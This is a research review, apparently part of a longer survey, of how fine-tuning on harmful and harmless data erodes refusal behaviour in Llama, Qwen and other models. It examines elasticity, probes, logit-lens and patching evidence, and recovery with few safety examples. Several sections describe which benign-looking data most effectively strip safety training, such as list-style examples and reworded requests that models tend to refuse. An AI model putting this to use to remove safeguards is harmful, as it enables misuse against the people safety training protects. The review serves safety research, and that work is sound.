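Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training tends to return a safety-trained model to its pretrained behavior rather than restore its safety behavior. They call this tendency elasticity and argue that it occurs because pretraining used much more data than safety training.

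They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. An efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which the model gives probability $p$, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to store that text in as few bits as possible. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits by compressing its largest dataset best.

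Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller safety dataset, and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new data. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$. As $D_3$ grows, both get worse, but at very different rates:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

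$\Theta$ means the two sides agree up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 100,000 times as large as the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens roughly 100,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weak spring, which represents the safety data, much farther than the stiff one.

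In this theorem, the model's fit to the pretraining data also worsens, but the model loses safety much faster, so the "return" to pretraining is only relative. The theorem also treats all three datasets as a single pool, so the order of training makes no difference. Real models learn from them one after another, and a model usually fits its most recent data best.

Ji and colleagues tested two consequences of elasticity. One, resistance, is that a model should move back toward its pretrained state more easily than away from it. They fine-tuned three pretrained Llama models and saved each at three points during training. Then they trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. Training toward the earlier version gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but on safety data the gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The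 two directions also used different target texts, so the earlier versions' outputs may have been easier to predict.

The other consequence, which they call rebound, is that models with more safety training should lose their safety faster. They trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. Safety dropped sharply at first, then leveled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

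All of these rebound tests on safety used unsafe answers, which teach the model to be unsafe whether or not it is elastic. Bach and colleagues offer some evidence from harmless data. They fine-tuned two models on different selections of examples from Dolly. The examples that required the largest weight changes left the models less safe and closer to their pretrained versions than examples that required moderate changes. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 18.4% after fine-tuning on the large-change examples and 5.8% after fine-tuning on the moderate-change ones.

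The examples that required large changes were often classification or short factual questions, with answers averaging only 11.5 tokens. Bach and colleagues attribute the large changes to the mismatch between these short answers and the original model's wordy style. This makes it hard to separate drift toward pretraining from a change in answer format. Bach and colleagues also don't say how far the original models were from the pretrained ones, so the comparison shows which examples pushed the models harder toward pretraining, but not whether fine-tuning brought them closer than they had been.

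### Have refusals ever come back this way?

Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Bach and colleagues show refusals returning while a model trains on harmless data. Bach and colleagues came closest to testing this, since they measured the attack success rate after each of their four harmless tasks. Under ordinary fine-tuning, it averaged 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 2.1% and 3.2% for the original models. The standard deviations were large, at 13.6 and 22.5 points, and they attribute such spreads to differences between the stages. But they report only averages over the stages, so the rate may have risen at every stage or risen and then fallen.

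Task order seems to matter a great deal. When Bach and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on random samples from the four datasets, ASR averaged 31.9%. With the same datasets in two other orders, it was 7.8% and 15.5%. So safety after a given stage probably depends on what the model has just learned as well as on how much fine-tuning it has had.

This makes a fall in ASR easy to misread. A model that has just trained on medical multiple-choice questions might respond to a request for bomb-making instructions with a single letter. Llama Guard, the classifier that Bach and colleagues used to judge answers, would probably rate that as safe. Testing the model on harmless requests as well helps to tell the possible causes apart:

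| Why ASR fell | Response to harmful requests | Response to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Safety behavior returned | Clear refusals | Normal, helpful answers |
| Format of the last task | Very short or oddly formatted answers | The same format |
| Lost ability to answer | Incoherent text | Incoherent text |
| Noise | Refusals in some training runs but not others | Normal, helpful answers |

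Pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests, so even clear refusals in every run would not be enough to show that the effects of safety training had returned. If a model that had almost entirely stopped refusing drifted back toward its pretrained state, as elasticity predicts, it might refuse some requests again without regaining anything from safety training. Refusals would be evidence of a return only if their rate were well above the pretrained model's. The new training data must also be neutral. This excludes realignment with good data from an unrelated subject, because those data still demonstrate good behavior.

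The obedient Llama 2 model would be a good subject for this experiment. It began its answers by announcing that it was AOA. Further training on harmless tasks might replace that fixed opening, much as the arithmetic task seems to have replaced the answer format that hid the monetary policy skill. If only the opening blocked the refusals, they should then reappear.

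## Whether harmful and harmless training data erode safety in the same way

In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) started the obedient Llama 2 model's answers to harmful requests with the first words of a refusal. The model often went on to answer the requests anyway. If it complied only because it had learned a fixed opening, the different opening should have brought its refusals back.

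Leong and colleagues compared two ways of breaking the safety behavior of Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained one copy on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and another on the ten identity examples by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of both models' answers at about 4.5 out of 5, compared with close to 1 for the original model. For the analysis, they chose versions of the two models with closely matched scores, so that a difference in overall harmfulness would not skew the comparison.

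Both datasets are adversarial, so the comparison says less about the ordinary instructions that most people use for fine-tuning.

### Three stages of a refusal

Leong and colleagues divide a refusal into three stages: recognizing that a request is harmful, beginning to refuse, and finishing the refusal without producing harmful content.

| Stage | Measurement | After harmful examples | After identity examples |
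|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing harm | Probes fitted on the original model | Accuracy drops sharply after layer 19 | Accuracy almost unchanged |
| Beginning a refusal | Change in the scores of refusal words | −7.0 on average | −3.9 on average |
| Finishing a refusal | Continuing from a supplied opening | Often turns harmful | Turns harmful more often |

For the first stage, they had to find where Llama 2 carries information about harm. They wrote 55 pairs of requests that differ in only a few words, much as "How can I make a bomb" differs from "How can I make a pie". They then used a technique called activation patching. While the model processed the harmless version, they replaced one of its activations with the matching one from the harmful version and measured how far this moved the model from "Sure" toward "Sorry" as its first word. By about layer 14, the information had moved from the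 harmful words to the last token before the answer, and later layers turned it into a refusal.

They then fitted probes at that last token in the original model and applied them unchanged to the two fine-tuned models. From about layer 14 to the end, the probes easily told harmful and harmless requests apart in both the original model and the one fine-tuned on identity examples. In the model fine-tuned on harmful examples, they worked up to layer 19 and then lost much of their accuracy.

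Training on the harmful examples also moved the activations for harmful requests much farther than those for harmless ones, while training on the identity examples moved both about equally. Leong and colleagues infer that identity training shifts activations at right angles to the harm direction. Equal distances don't prove this, because a shift along the harm direction could also be the same for every request. But such a shift would probably have disrupted the fixed probes, and identity training didn't disrupt them.

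The second stage concerns the first word of the answer. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The score for "Sorry" fell by 10.3 points after training on the harmful examples and by 5.1 after training on the identity examples. Relative to a word whose score didn't change, "Sorry" became about 30,000 times less likely in the first case and 160 times less likely in the second. Scores for openings that lead into an answer, such as "Here" and "To", rose by about four points on average in both models.

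To see which layers caused these changes, Leong and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that converts the output of a single component directly into word scores. In both models, the last MLP block had the largest effect. It strongly raised the scores of compliant openings but barely lowered those of refusal words. The attention blocks above layer 23 also shifted the scores toward compliance. This is close to what we would expect from suppression, where lower layers still produce a refusal signal but a stronger signal from later layers overrides it.

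Training on the harmful examples also made MLP blocks in roughly layers 18 to 23 contribute less to the refusal words. These are the layers where the probes began to fail. Harmful training thus weakened the refusal signal itself, while identity training mostly overrode it. These results come from one model and ten examples of each kind.

### Refusals that break off

For the third stage, Leong and colleagues took refusals written by the original model, cut them off at different lengths, and had the fine-tuned models continue them. They counted the unsafe answers and divided by the number the same model gave without a supplied opening. Even with openings of up to 50 tokens, this ratio stayed at around 50%. For example, a model that normally gave 80 unsafe answers would still give about 40 when given the start of a long refusal.

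The identity-trained model did worse than the other, although about half of its unsafe answers disappeared with the longest openings. That result contradicts Leong and colleagues' statement in their introduction that the model almost always produced harmful content regardless of the opening. Adding Llama 2's default safety prompt helped both models only a little.

This result counts against simple suppression, because if fine-tuning had only blocked the first words of a refusal, supplying those words should have been enough to restore it. The result also seems inconsistent with simple removal, which would have left something like the pretrained model. In a similar test by Qi, Panda and colleagues, the pretrained Llama 2 model gave harmful answers only 3 to 24% as often as usual when its response began with the start of a refusal. The tests differed in their details, but the fine-tuned models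 seem to have been worse at continuing a refusal than this model, which had no safety training. Fine-tuning probably also added a tendency to return to the request that is strong enough to interrupt a refusal.

A newer model shows the same behavior without any supplied words. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen coding model on harmful cybersecurity examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. In 83 cases, it started to refuse and then produced harmful content. The model was more than 90% likely to open with a refusal on 32 of the requests, but it still went on to produce harmful content after starting to refuse in 22 of them.

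Tian and colleagues also tested whether protecting the opening of a response is enough. They trained five models on harmful data along with eight harmful requests paired with refusals. Without the refusal training, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 95.1%. Training on just the first token of each refusal reduced it only to 61.7%, while training on the whole refusal reduced it to 23.1%.

### Recognition outlasts refusal

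Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps in other models too. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds markers after the request. Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful one, while those at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model would refuse.

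Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the first of these places. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes a model refuse. To tell the two apart, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model switched to "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, but generally stayed with "No" when they added the refusal direction. The refusal direction can evidently make a model decline without making it classify the request as harmful.

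*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar split in a multilingual model. The change that accompanies refusal is nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer. The harm signal peaks in the middle layers, while the refusal change keeps growing toward the final layers.

When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal stayed largely unchanged. This seems to contradict Leong and colleagues, who found that the signal they measured faded in the upper layers of Llama 2 after harmful training. But they placed their probes at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found the decision to refuse, so the signal that faded may have been that decision and not the recognition of harm.

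The models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data fit this reading. In those that had stopped refusing, the signal faded only between the end of the request and the answer. By this measure, the effect of ordinary harmless data looks more like that of the harmful examples than that of the identity examples.

The type of probe also matters. Leong and colleagues kept theirs fixed, while Tian and colleagues fitted new ones to each fine-tuned model. In three models that answered 97 to 98% of harmful requests on one benchmark, the new probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time in the late layers. The signal was still there, but the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 54.4° on average across five models, and by 72° in one of them. At 54.4°, a step of length 1 along the new direction moves only 0.58 along the old one,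 so a fixed probe can miss much of a signal that a new probe finds easily.

Refusal itself weakened much more. Tian and colleagues measured it by adding up the probabilities of 22 standard refusal openings. The total ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 in the five original models, and training on harmful data reduced it to between 0.03 and 0.07.

These models could still refuse, though. They refused an average of 59% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a prompt set that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from about 4% before training. Tian and colleagues don't explain the increase. If other researchers can reproduce it, harmful training left the models able to refuse, but their refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

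Safety training may contribute little to the recognition of harm that survives fine-tuning. The earlier comparisons with pretrained models suggested this, and *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* adds causal evidence. Harmfulness directions taken from late pretraining checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, could steer its finished chat version. The effect was modest, and directions from later stages of training worked much better.

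### Why some harmless examples do so much damage

Harmless datasets differ greatly in how much they erode safety, and so do examples within the same dataset. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, suspected that the damaging examples resemble harmful ones, and measured resemblance by either the activations an example produces or the change it would make to the weights. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, Llama-2-7b-Chat had an attack success rate of 13.0%. After training on the 100 whose activations most resembled those of harmful examples, the rate was 71.0%, slightly higher than after training on 100 openly harmful examples.

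Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics problems. This is consistent with Leong and colleagues' finding that the first token that gained most from harmful training was "1", the start of a numbered list. Answers to harmful requests are often written as steps, so training a model on numbered lists about harmless subjects may also train it to begin a harmful answer.

Resemblance to harmful data can't be the full explanation. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples only by how closely their weight changes resembled those from harmful data, the 100 least similar examples produced an attack success rate of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the 100 most similar. The ranking separated damaging examples from safer ones only after they also considered how closely each example resembled a refusal. The top 100 then produced a rate of 66.5% and the bottom 100 a rate of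 3.8%. So pulling the model away from refusing seems to matter at least as much as resembling harmful data. Researchers have since used Llama and Qwen models to test the separate question of whether the weight changes have to conflict with those from safety training.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, selected harmless examples that had an unusually large effect on the model, without comparing them to harmful ones. Fine-tuning on these outliers damaged safety about as much as fine-tuning on harmful examples. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2-7b-Chat scored 1.21 after fine-tuning on 100 random Dolly examples, 3.71 after 100 outliers and 3.55 after 100 harmful examples.

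Guan and colleagues' first method mostly picked examples with very short answers. A plausible explanation is that when an answer is only a few tokens long, all of the training falls on the opening, where a refusal would begin. But when they corrected for length, the new selection had longer answers and damaged safety even more, so short answers are not the only ones that erode safety.

Neither explanation has held up well as a general rule. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both methods to rank all the examples in each dataset by predicted risk, took 1,000 examples from each of five risk levels, and trained three models on each set. If the predictions were good, harm would fall steadily from the highest risk level to the lowest. It did so in one of six combinations of model and dataset for the similarity method based on weight changes, and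 in none for the outlier method. For Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, ASR was 2.9% at the outlier method's highest risk level and 25.8% at its lowest. Both methods were built to find the 100 most damaging examples rather than to rank thousands, but an explanation of why harmless data erodes safety should also hold for examples in the middle of the ranking.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a different explanation, a gradual drift of the weights. They trained each original model, with weights $\theta_0$, on harmful data and recorded the total change $V$. Then they fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and measured, at each step $t$, how far it had moved in the same direction:

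$$p(t) = (\theta_t - \theta_0)\cdot\frac{V}{\|V\|}$$

In all six combinations, $p$ rose steadily while safety declined. In Qwen3-8B, safety declined slowly while the drift was fastest and then collapsed as the drift slowed, which may mean that the model can drift a certain amount before it loses most of its safety behavior.

Harmful and harmless fine-tuning both teach a model to reproduce written answers to questions, so we should expect them to move it in somewhat similar directions, even apart from any effect on safety. Comparing this shared movement with the direction set by a second harmless dataset would show how much of it has to do with safety.

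### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue most directly, in *Safety Offset Learning*, that harmful and harmless data erode safety through the same mechanism. Harmful examples train a model to answer requests that it would have refused. A harmless example can do the same if the model tends to refuse the request by mistake, perhaps because it sounds harmful. In both cases, they argue, the model learns to answer instead of refusing, and it can then do so for requests it never saw in training.

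They reworded harmless requests to make the original model more likely to refuse them, and paired the reworded requests with ordinary helpful answers. A content filter flagged none of these examples as harmful. The table shows the average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, of the models' answers to AdvBench requests after training on different kinds of data.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
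|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Alpaca examples | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Alpaca examples that resemble harmful ones | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Obedient identity | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Harmless requests that models tend to refuse | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Harmful requests and answers | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

Fine-tuning damaged safety more when the original model was more likely to refuse the requests in the training data. Wang, Hu and colleagues made four versions of the same 100 examples, with identical answers. The original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions, and the harmfulness scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively.

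Training on requests that the original model strongly tended to refuse did not always erode its safety, however. If those requests shared an obvious surface feature, the model could learn to ignore that feature and go on refusing everything else. In one comparison, the original model refused more than 90% of the requests in each of two datasets. Training on the dataset with such a feature led to an attack success rate of 5%, while training on the other led to 69%. Each result comes from a single training run, but noise is unlikely to account for a difference that large.

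### One mechanism or several

Other evidence points to a shared mechanism. Tian and colleagues found that training a code model on harmful examples from general subjects made it more willing to write malicious code than training it on harmful cybersecurity examples did. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post by Zhao and colleagues, suggests a reason for this spread. They found that a model represents different kinds of harm differently but uses much the same refusal signal for all of them, so weakening that signal in one area would weaken it in the others. A single safety example has also repaired models after both harmful and benign fine-tuning.

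But learning to answer refused requests doesn't explain all the erosion from harmless data. In experiments by Wang, Hu and colleagues, the original Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2% of the Alpaca examples that resemble harmful ones, so it had few refusals to unlearn. Training on those examples still made it somewhat more harmful than training on ordinary Alpaca examples did, and in earlier work on Llama 2 they severely damaged the model's safety. Training on lists and short answers probably erodes safety by changing how the model begins its answers, whether or not it would have refused the requests in the training data.

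The weights don't show one clear mechanism either. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared the weight changes from different datasets early in training, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two harmful datasets had a similarity of only 0.26 to each other. Ordinary harmless data scored 0.29 with one of them and 0.11 with the other. The reworded requests scored 0.30 and 0.14, hardly more than the ordinary data. They stood out a little more in a small share of the weights, but Wang, Hu and colleagues had chosen those weights because the reworded requests and ordinary data differed most in their effect on them.

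Different harmful datasets can also damage different stages of a refusal. After Tian and colleagues trained the Qwen code model on general harmful examples, it had only a 0.05 probability of beginning with a refusal. The same model trained on cybersecurity examples was more than 60% likely to begin with a refusal for 100 of the 110 test requests, but it usually abandoned the refusal partway through. The two measurements used different requests, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

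Different kinds of data probably produce the same failure in different ways. In every case with internal measurements, the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but something fails between recognizing the request and finishing the answer. Where this happens depends on the data and the model, and is hard to predict from whether the data is harmful. Identity data left the refusal signal in Llama 2 largely intact, yet that model was the worse of the two at finishing a refusal. Similar data barely affected the three newer models in the table. A developer who knows only that the fine-tuning data was harmless therefore can't assume that the refusals are merely suppressed.

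## Llama and Qwen models that stopped refusing after 100 harmless examples

The strongest argument that harmless data only suppresses refusals comes from *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Ten safety examples were enough to lower the ASR of models broken this way to 0%. They conclude that the models still had the representations they needed to refuse, and that fine-tuning had broken routing, their term for the step that turns those representations into a refusal.

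They tested Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three versions each. One was the released model. The other two had extra training on 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests, each paired with an explicit refusal written by GPT-4o. They then fine-tuned all the weights on Alpaca for five passes through the data, which comes to 25 updates with 100 examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the 330 harmful requests by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, averaged over two random seeds.

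| Model | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama with 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama with 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen with 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen with 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

Extra safety training gave little protection, and the first 100 examples caused almost all the damage. Training on 100 examples from Dolly instead gave rates between 64.5% and 79.6%. A Llama version trained for safety with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, went from 0% to 67.0%.

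Part of this collapse may come from the training settings. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut the ASR after harmless fine-tuning from 16% to under 5% in two smaller Llama models. Guo and colleagues' settings also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, from 68.6% to 55.0% in those 25 updates. But Qwen lost fewer than five points on MMLU and still went from refusing almost all harmful requests to answering most of them. Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, at a lower learning rate but for 200 steps, and the model then complied with 54 to 84% of harmful requests.

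### Examples chosen to avoid a conflict

A common explanation for this kind of damage is gradient conflict. A gradient is the direction in which training on an example would change the weights, and for some harmless examples that direction may undo safety training. If gradient conflict fully explained the damage, a model trained only on examples without it should still refuse harmful requests.

Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples with two selection methods, one from He and colleagues and one from Guan and colleagues. They then trained Llama on the 100 lowest-ranked examples from each method.

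| Llama version | 100 random examples | Bottom 100, He and colleagues' method | Bottom 100, Guan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra refusals | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra refusals | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding the supposedly conflicting examples lowered the attack success rate by up to 29 percentage points, but the rate never fell below 52%. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't needed to cause it.

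I would trust this more if the bottom examples had been shown to be free of conflict with safety training.

The first method, as they describe it, ranks examples only by how closely their gradients resemble those of harmful data. This ranking alone fails to pick out the safer examples, as He and colleagues had already found. The second method makes no comparison with safety data. So the lowest-ranked examples may still have pushed the model away from refusing. A direct test would compare each example's gradient with the gradient from the 256 or 10,000 refusals that Guo and colleagues had used.

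### Sharpness in the last layer

Guo and colleagues' own explanation starts from how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta$ by a small amount $\Delta\theta$. The resulting change in the model's output probabilities is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\Delta\theta}\big)\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta,$$

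where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The largest eigenvalue of $F$, written $\lambda$, is the sharpness. It gives the effect of a step in the most sensitive direction: a step of length $\alpha$ changes the output by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\alpha^2$. With $\lambda = 2$, a step of length 0.1 causes a change of 0.01. If $\lambda$ grows 11.2-fold, the same step causes a change of 0.112.

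They measured sharpness separately for each block of weights, using 100 harmful requests with refusals, and made three observations about Llama:

- A few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. The top direction held 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for SciQ, a set of science questions that served as a comparison.
- Extra safety training lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers.
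- Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP block. For science questions, the rise in the last layer was only 1.2-fold.

They argue that refusals depend on a narrow path through the last layers, and that harmless fine-tuning makes this path fragile while leaving the rest of the model mostly unchanged.

The way they estimated $F$ allows a less interesting explanation. By definition, $F$ averages over answers the model itself would give. They used fixed refusals $y_i$ instead:

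$$\hat F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,g_i^{\top},\qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The gradient $g_i$ is small when the model assigns the refusal a high probability and large when it doesn't. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's score is $1-p$. If the probability of "Sorry" drops from 0.99 to 0.5, the gradient rises from 0.01 to 0.5. Since $\hat F$ squares the gradients, that drop alone would raise the estimate 2,500-fold.

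So a model that stops refusing will tend to look sharper on refusals as a result. The hundredfold drop after extra safety training can also be explained by overlapping data, since the 100 test refusals came from the data used for the 10,000-example version. Refusals also resemble one another far more than answers to science questions do, so it's unsurprising that their gradients share a few directions. None of this explains why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers while it rose in the last one, so the location of the changes may still be informative. But the 11.2-fold rise is poor evidence of what caused the collapse.

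By this measure, the versions with extra safety training started out much flatter, which on this account should have made them more robust. But the version with 256 extra refusals ended up with the highest attack success rate of all.

### A refusal signal that compliance overtakes

Guo and colleagues used the logit lens to examine the layers of the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals. At each layer, just before the first word of the answer, they subtracted the highest score of any compliant word from the highest score of any refusal word. When this margin is positive, the scores favor refusal.

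Before the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score grew through the late layers and ended higher than the compliance score. Afterwards it still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal score never exceeded it. Leong and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the obedient Llama 2 model.

This is decent evidence against complete removal. The evidence that safety training survived would be stronger if the refusal score didn't also rise in a pretrained model, but Guo and colleagues didn't check one.

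The logit lens only observes, so Guo and colleagues also intervened. They ran the same harmful request through the model before and after harmless fine-tuning, copied the first model's activations at one layer into the second, and measured how much of the lost margin came back:

$$\text{Effect}(\ell)=\frac{m^{(\ell)}-m^{\text{broken}}}{m^{\text{intact}}-m^{\text{broken}}}$$

Here $m^{\text{intact}}$ and $m^{\text{broken}}$ are the two models' average margins, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the broken model's margin after the patch at layer $\ell$. Patching the last layer restored 96.9%. Copying from the broken model into the intact one made the intact model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the last layer is the main cause of the change in behavior.

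Copying the intact model's last-layer activations into the fine-tuned model reveals little about where fine-tuning did the damage. After the last layer, a model only normalizes the activations and converts them into word scores, so the patched model will choose almost the same next word as the intact one wherever the damage happened. The same patch would carry over almost any other difference in how two models begin an answer. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* treats this last-layer patch as the ceiling against which to judge the other layers.

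In such an experiment, only the results from earlier layers can help locate the damage. Guo and colleagues found that the effect grew with depth and was largest at the end, which fits damage in the late layers. But they replaced the activations at only one token position, so later layers could still draw on the broken model's activations at every other position. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* replaced a layer's full state, both for the prompt and at every step of the answer, and refusals returned when the replaced layer was in the middle or later. In one Llama model, replacing layer 15 of 32 was enough to restore half as much refusal as replacing the last layer. Those models had been broken with harmful examples, so the damage may be in a different place, but the result shows that the answer can depend heavily on which activations are replaced.

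Cao and colleagues offer a more direct comparison, because they fine-tuned on harmless data. In their fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the frozen probes measured only 23 to 26% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests just before the answer. Across their eight models, the versions that had stopped refusing began to differ from the others 30% to 69% of the way through the layers, and in five models this happened by the halfway point. They say the effect is not confined to the last layer.

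They also placed individual requests on a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is where the average harmful request was before fine-tuning. Just before the answer, the harmful requests that a model went on to answer had drifted to 0.39, while those it still refused were at 0.62. This fits the general idea of routing, in which a model detects a harmful request but the detection doesn't lead to a refusal. It doesn't fit a break confined to the last layer. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the drift causes the failure, and fine-tuning also disturbs unrelated information at this position. A probe for the length of the request lost much of its separation there, even in models that kept refusing.

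### Ten examples, then fifty

Guo and colleagues' main evidence for suppression is that safety behavior returned after very little training. In both Llama and Qwen, ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. With their recovery settings, ten examples amount to about ten updates, at a fifth of the learning rate used in the harmless fine-tuning.

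Like Zheng and colleagues' repair of the obedient Llama 2 model, this experiment has no comparison with a model that never had safety training. The 256 and 10,000 extra refusals can't replace that comparison, because Guo and colleagues added them to models that already refused most harmful requests and don't report whether ten would have worked as well. We therefore can't calculate how many fewer examples a model needs to relearn refusal than to learn it the first time.

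They also didn't test whether the repaired models still answered harmless requests. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, give some reason to worry. After the repair with 50 examples, the fully fine-tuned Llama with 10,000 extra refusals dropped from 66.5% to 55.8%, and the matching Qwen model dropped from 78.6% to 65.5%. Training on refusals may have made these models more likely to say no, though the versions with 256 extra refusals didn't get worse.

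The more telling result is that the repair restored refusals but not general knowledge. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples had reduced the released Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 28.0%, barely above guessing. The score of the version with 10,000 extra refusals had fallen to 27.6%, and was still only 28.1% after the repair.

This suggests that the model lost knowledge, but doesn't prove it. Zheng and colleagues' biography model also scored very low until they retrained it on questions of the right kind, and nobody tried that here. The released Llama still got 55.4% on a set of easier science questions, down from 82.2%, so it hadn't lost everything. If most of the missing knowledge was gone, then either the refusal mechanism survived training that wiped out much of the rest of the model, or refusing is so simple that even a badly damaged model can learn it from 50 examples. The recovery experiment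 doesn't show which explanation is right, and the second seems at least as likely.

### Starting the answer with "I'm sorry"

Guo and colleagues also tried to bring refusals back without training, by making the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry". This lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.85% in the fine-tuned Llama with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.12% in the version with 10,000. They take this as evidence that the models' knowledge about safety had survived.

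The knowledge could just as well come from pretraining. Qi, Panda and colleagues had already found that the pretrained Llama 2 and Gemma-7B rarely give a harmful answer after the start of a refusal. In *ALIGNBEAM*, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran a similar test on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, which is from the same family that Guo and colleagues used. They started each answer with "I cannot comply with that request because". The last column of the table gives the share of harmful answers that this opening eliminated.

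| Model | Opening | Harmful answers | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1, 256 extra refusals | "I'm sorry" | 85.7% → 34.9% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1, 10,000 extra refusals | "I'm sorry" | 59.6% → 2.1% | 96% |
| Pretrained Llama 2 | "I apologize" | 68.6% → 14.4% | 79% |
| Pretrained Gemma | "I apologize" | 85.4% → 14.1% | 83% |
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 | "I cannot comply…" | 47.5% → 1.0% | 98% |

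The last row uses different requests and a different judge, and its opening commits the model to refusing much more firmly than an apology does. Even so, the apology worked less well on the version with 256 extra refusals than on two models that had never had safety training, so that result is no evidence that safety training survived.

The version with 10,000 extra refusals is a better case. It had the same harmless fine-tuning and the same opening as the other version but did far better, most likely because something from the extra refusals was still there. That could be something modest, such as a strong tendency to follow "I'm sorry" with "but I can't help with that".

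Chawla and colleagues found that the opening raised the pretrained Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 17.5% to 97.7%, counted by stock phrases, and its refusals of harmless ones from 10% to 29%. With the opening, the model refused more of both, but it refused harmful requests far more often. Since a model that was only pretrained responded this selectively, a selective response to the opening wouldn't show that a model had kept its safety training.

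### Slower erosion with LoRA

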